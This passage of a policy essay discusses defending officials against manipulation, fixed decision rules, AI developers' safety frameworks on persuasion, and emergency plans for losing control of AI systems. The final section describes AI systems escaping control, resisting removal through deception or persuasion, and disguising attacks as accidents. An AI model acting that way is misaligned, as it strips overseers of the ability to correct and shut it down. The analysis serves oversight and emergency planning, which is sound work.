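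Choosing first has another drawback for officials, since people tend to stick to their first answer and may defend it harder once they have written it down. If a controller shaped an official's first impression, choosing first helps preserve the controller's influence.

An automatic check like Anthropic's avoids these problems because it doesn't tire, and it lets people concentrate on the few requests it can't settle. But someone who studies the check can look for what it misses.

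### When a fixed rule helps

Fixed rules make an official harder to pressure but easier to predict. If a railway always stops its trains after a report of damage, nobody can talk its staff into running them, but anyone who knows the rule can stop the trains with a false report.

Some arithmetic helps to show when the exchange is worthwhile. Let *H* be the harm from ignoring a real warning, *c* the cost of acting on a false one, and *m* the share of real warnings that an official deciding case by case would be talked out of. Suppose there are *n* hoaxes for every real warning. A rule of always acting then costs *nc* for each real warning, and judgment costs *mH*, even if the official spots every hoax. The rule is better when

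*n* < *mH* / *c*.

On the railway, running a train onto a broken bridge is 1,000 times as bad as stopping trains for nothing. If officials would otherwise be talked out of acting on 10% of real warnings, the rule is worth having unless there are more than 100 hoaxes for each real warning. In nuclear retaliation, if acting on a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a real attack, then with the same 10% the rule is worth having only if there is fewer than one false alarm for every ten real attacks. The Cold War produced several false alarms and no attack, so the rule would not have been worth having then.

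Publishing a rule can increase *n*, because a controller who learns what triggers the rule may try to fake the trigger. The best triggers are therefore hard to fake. "Close the port if the harbour master and the coastguard both confirm the threat in person" is a safer rule than "close the port if a credible video appears". An agency can also publish the rule but withhold some details, such as which colleague will make the confirming call.

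Rules work well for decisions that are easy to reverse and for the checks that come before a decision, but much less well for irreversible decisions.

| Situation | What to fix beforehand | What to leave to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports damage to a railway bridge | Stop the trains at once | When to restart them |
| A familiar voice asks for money or a secret | Call back on a known number | Whether to agree |
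| A source promises better evidence soon | The last day for waiting | What the evidence means if it arrives |
| An AI system gets out of its test environment | Stop it automatically | Why it happened and whether to restart it |
| Sensors report a missile attack | Who must confirm it, and by which channels | How to respond |

Officials who don't rely on rules sometimes distrust everything instead, which can help a controller. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of inoculation games and found that players became more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true news from fake. An official trained in this way might dismiss both the forged video of saboteurs and the real one.

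Verifying messages also takes time. If an office receives 100 messages a day and each takes 20 minutes to verify, checking them all takes more than 33 hours of work. It would be better to check only the messages that would change a decision if they were true. If there are five of these, checking them takes less than two hours, and they are also the ones a controller would most want to forge. This works less well against small reports that build up slowly, because none of them would change a decision by itself.

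### Duties on the companies that make AI

Officials can't inspect the models others use against them, so some of the defence depends on developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic treat persuasion differently.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

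If a model reaches the threshold, then before releasing it to outsiders Google must develop and test safeguards and write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable). The company recommends protecting such a model's weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as criminals. It argues against costlier security because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

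That reasoning fits mass persuasion better than reflexive control. A false report can do its harm within the 25 minutes a commander has to decide, and society at large will never see it. The recommended security is also not meant to keep out state intelligence services, which are among those most likely to attempt reflexive control. Still, a state that already has a good model, or can download one, would gain little by stealing Google's.

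Google may also count a release as low-risk if other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for one company, since withholding its model would prevent little harm. But if every company reasons the same way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique on Substack, criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

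Google does apply the threshold. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation that includes testing by outsiders. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but none on manipulation.

The same framework deals separately with models that might mislead their overseers. A model reaches a lower threshold if it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Google would then periodically reassess the risk, including from using the model inside the company, and add monitoring if necessary.

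Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk. The company said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, but the reasons it gave concerned cyberattacks.

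OpenAI's approach has some merit. Whether a persuasive message does harm depends heavily on who receives it and why. A test on volunteers can't capture that, but investigators can sometimes see a real campaign. The ban on lobbying also covers some attempts to influence officials. But an investigation starts only after someone has used the model, and a well-designed operation against one official might consist of a few polite letters, which investigators might not notice.

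Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy but made no commitments about it, because it considered the capability not yet well enough understood. Its 2026 constitution for Claude prohibits the model from creating false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. The prohibited conduct is unusually close to the definition of reflexive control, and the prohibition would matter a great deal to an overseer who depends on Claude's reports. But it covers only Claude's own conduct. A user's request for a one-sided letter to a minister comes under the company's rules on use.

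Outside tests suggest that models apply such rules unevenly. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, describes a test of whether models will try to persuade people of things ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous. Leading models nearly always refused to help with a crime directly, yet many readily agreed to persuade someone else to commit it. In a later round of testing, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. The test measures models' willingness to persuade, so it complements Google's threshold, which concerns their ability.

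The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must always assess. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page defines this as the risk that a model helps someone to distort what people believe or do. Its possible targets are "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", which includes officials. The text emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

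This wording covers reflexive control better than Google's because it does not require a model to influence many people. It mentions behaviour as well as beliefs, so it could apply to the committee chair who delays a vote without changing their mind. If an AI system misled a duty officer about itself, that would probably come under another of the four risks, loss of control, which the code links to deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

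CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with binding rules in the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for the EU even though it dropped the subject from its own framework.

The Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. However, it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. None of these duties binds a foreign intelligence service that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. They are more useful against private lobbyists and fraudsters, who mostly rent their models from companies that can cut them off.

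### Plans for losing control of an AI system

If an AI system escapes its overseers' control, someone has to decide quickly whether to declare an emergency. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for declaring one. It also found that companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a problem, and that governments lacked a common way to analyse it.

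Without a threshold, officials would have to decide what counts as an emergency during one. People could always argue for keeping the system on by calling the incident a fault, or for shutting it off by calling any odd behaviour an escape. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. They want developers to write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. Governments should consider requiring companies to report incidents, and should protect employees who disclose risks.

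*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different responses to accidents and to deliberate resistance by an AI system. For accidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, it recommends automatic circuit-breakers that are easy to reset, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. For an AI system that is deliberately working against its overseers, it recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures, each authorised by a human. The most extreme include shutting down power grids and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

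This division largely agrees with the reasoning behind fixed rules, since a circuit-breaker is easy to reset and a dead power grid is hard to restore. But the division requires officials to know whether they face an accident or an adversary, and the duty officer could not tell. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his plan. A hostile system, or a person acting through it, would have good reason to make an attack look like an accident, because accidents call for the milder response.

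He also argues for backup power and stockpiles of food and medicine, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the country can survive it. This extends the rehearsal argument to a whole country. These preparations are expensive, but much of the spending would also help in a storm or a war.

The Institute for Security and Technology has run two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a scenario without switching anything off. A more demanding drill would have a hospital or an army unit work without its AI system for a day, while the people in charge received some false reports and some callers urged them to turn it back on.

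The decision to restart a system may be more vulnerable than the decision to stop it. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might use deception or persuasion to resist removal. Suppose three overseers each have an independent 10% chance of being wrongly persuaded. If any one of them can restart the system, the chance of a wrong restart is 27%. If all three must agree, it is 0.1%. An organisation might therefore let any one overseer stop the system but require all three to restart it. On the same assumption, an outsider would then have a 27% chance of tricking someone into stopping the system. That risk is tolerable for a system that sorts letters, but perhaps not for one that runs air defence.

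Better technical security may make this human weakness more important. Gruetzemacher builds on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, who propose closing off an AI system's most reliable routes of attack until it has to use ones that are likely to fail or be noticed, such as persuading people. Under that plan, the people with the authority to restart a system would be among the last barriers to an attack, and they would need training and independent evidence as much as the computers need technical security.
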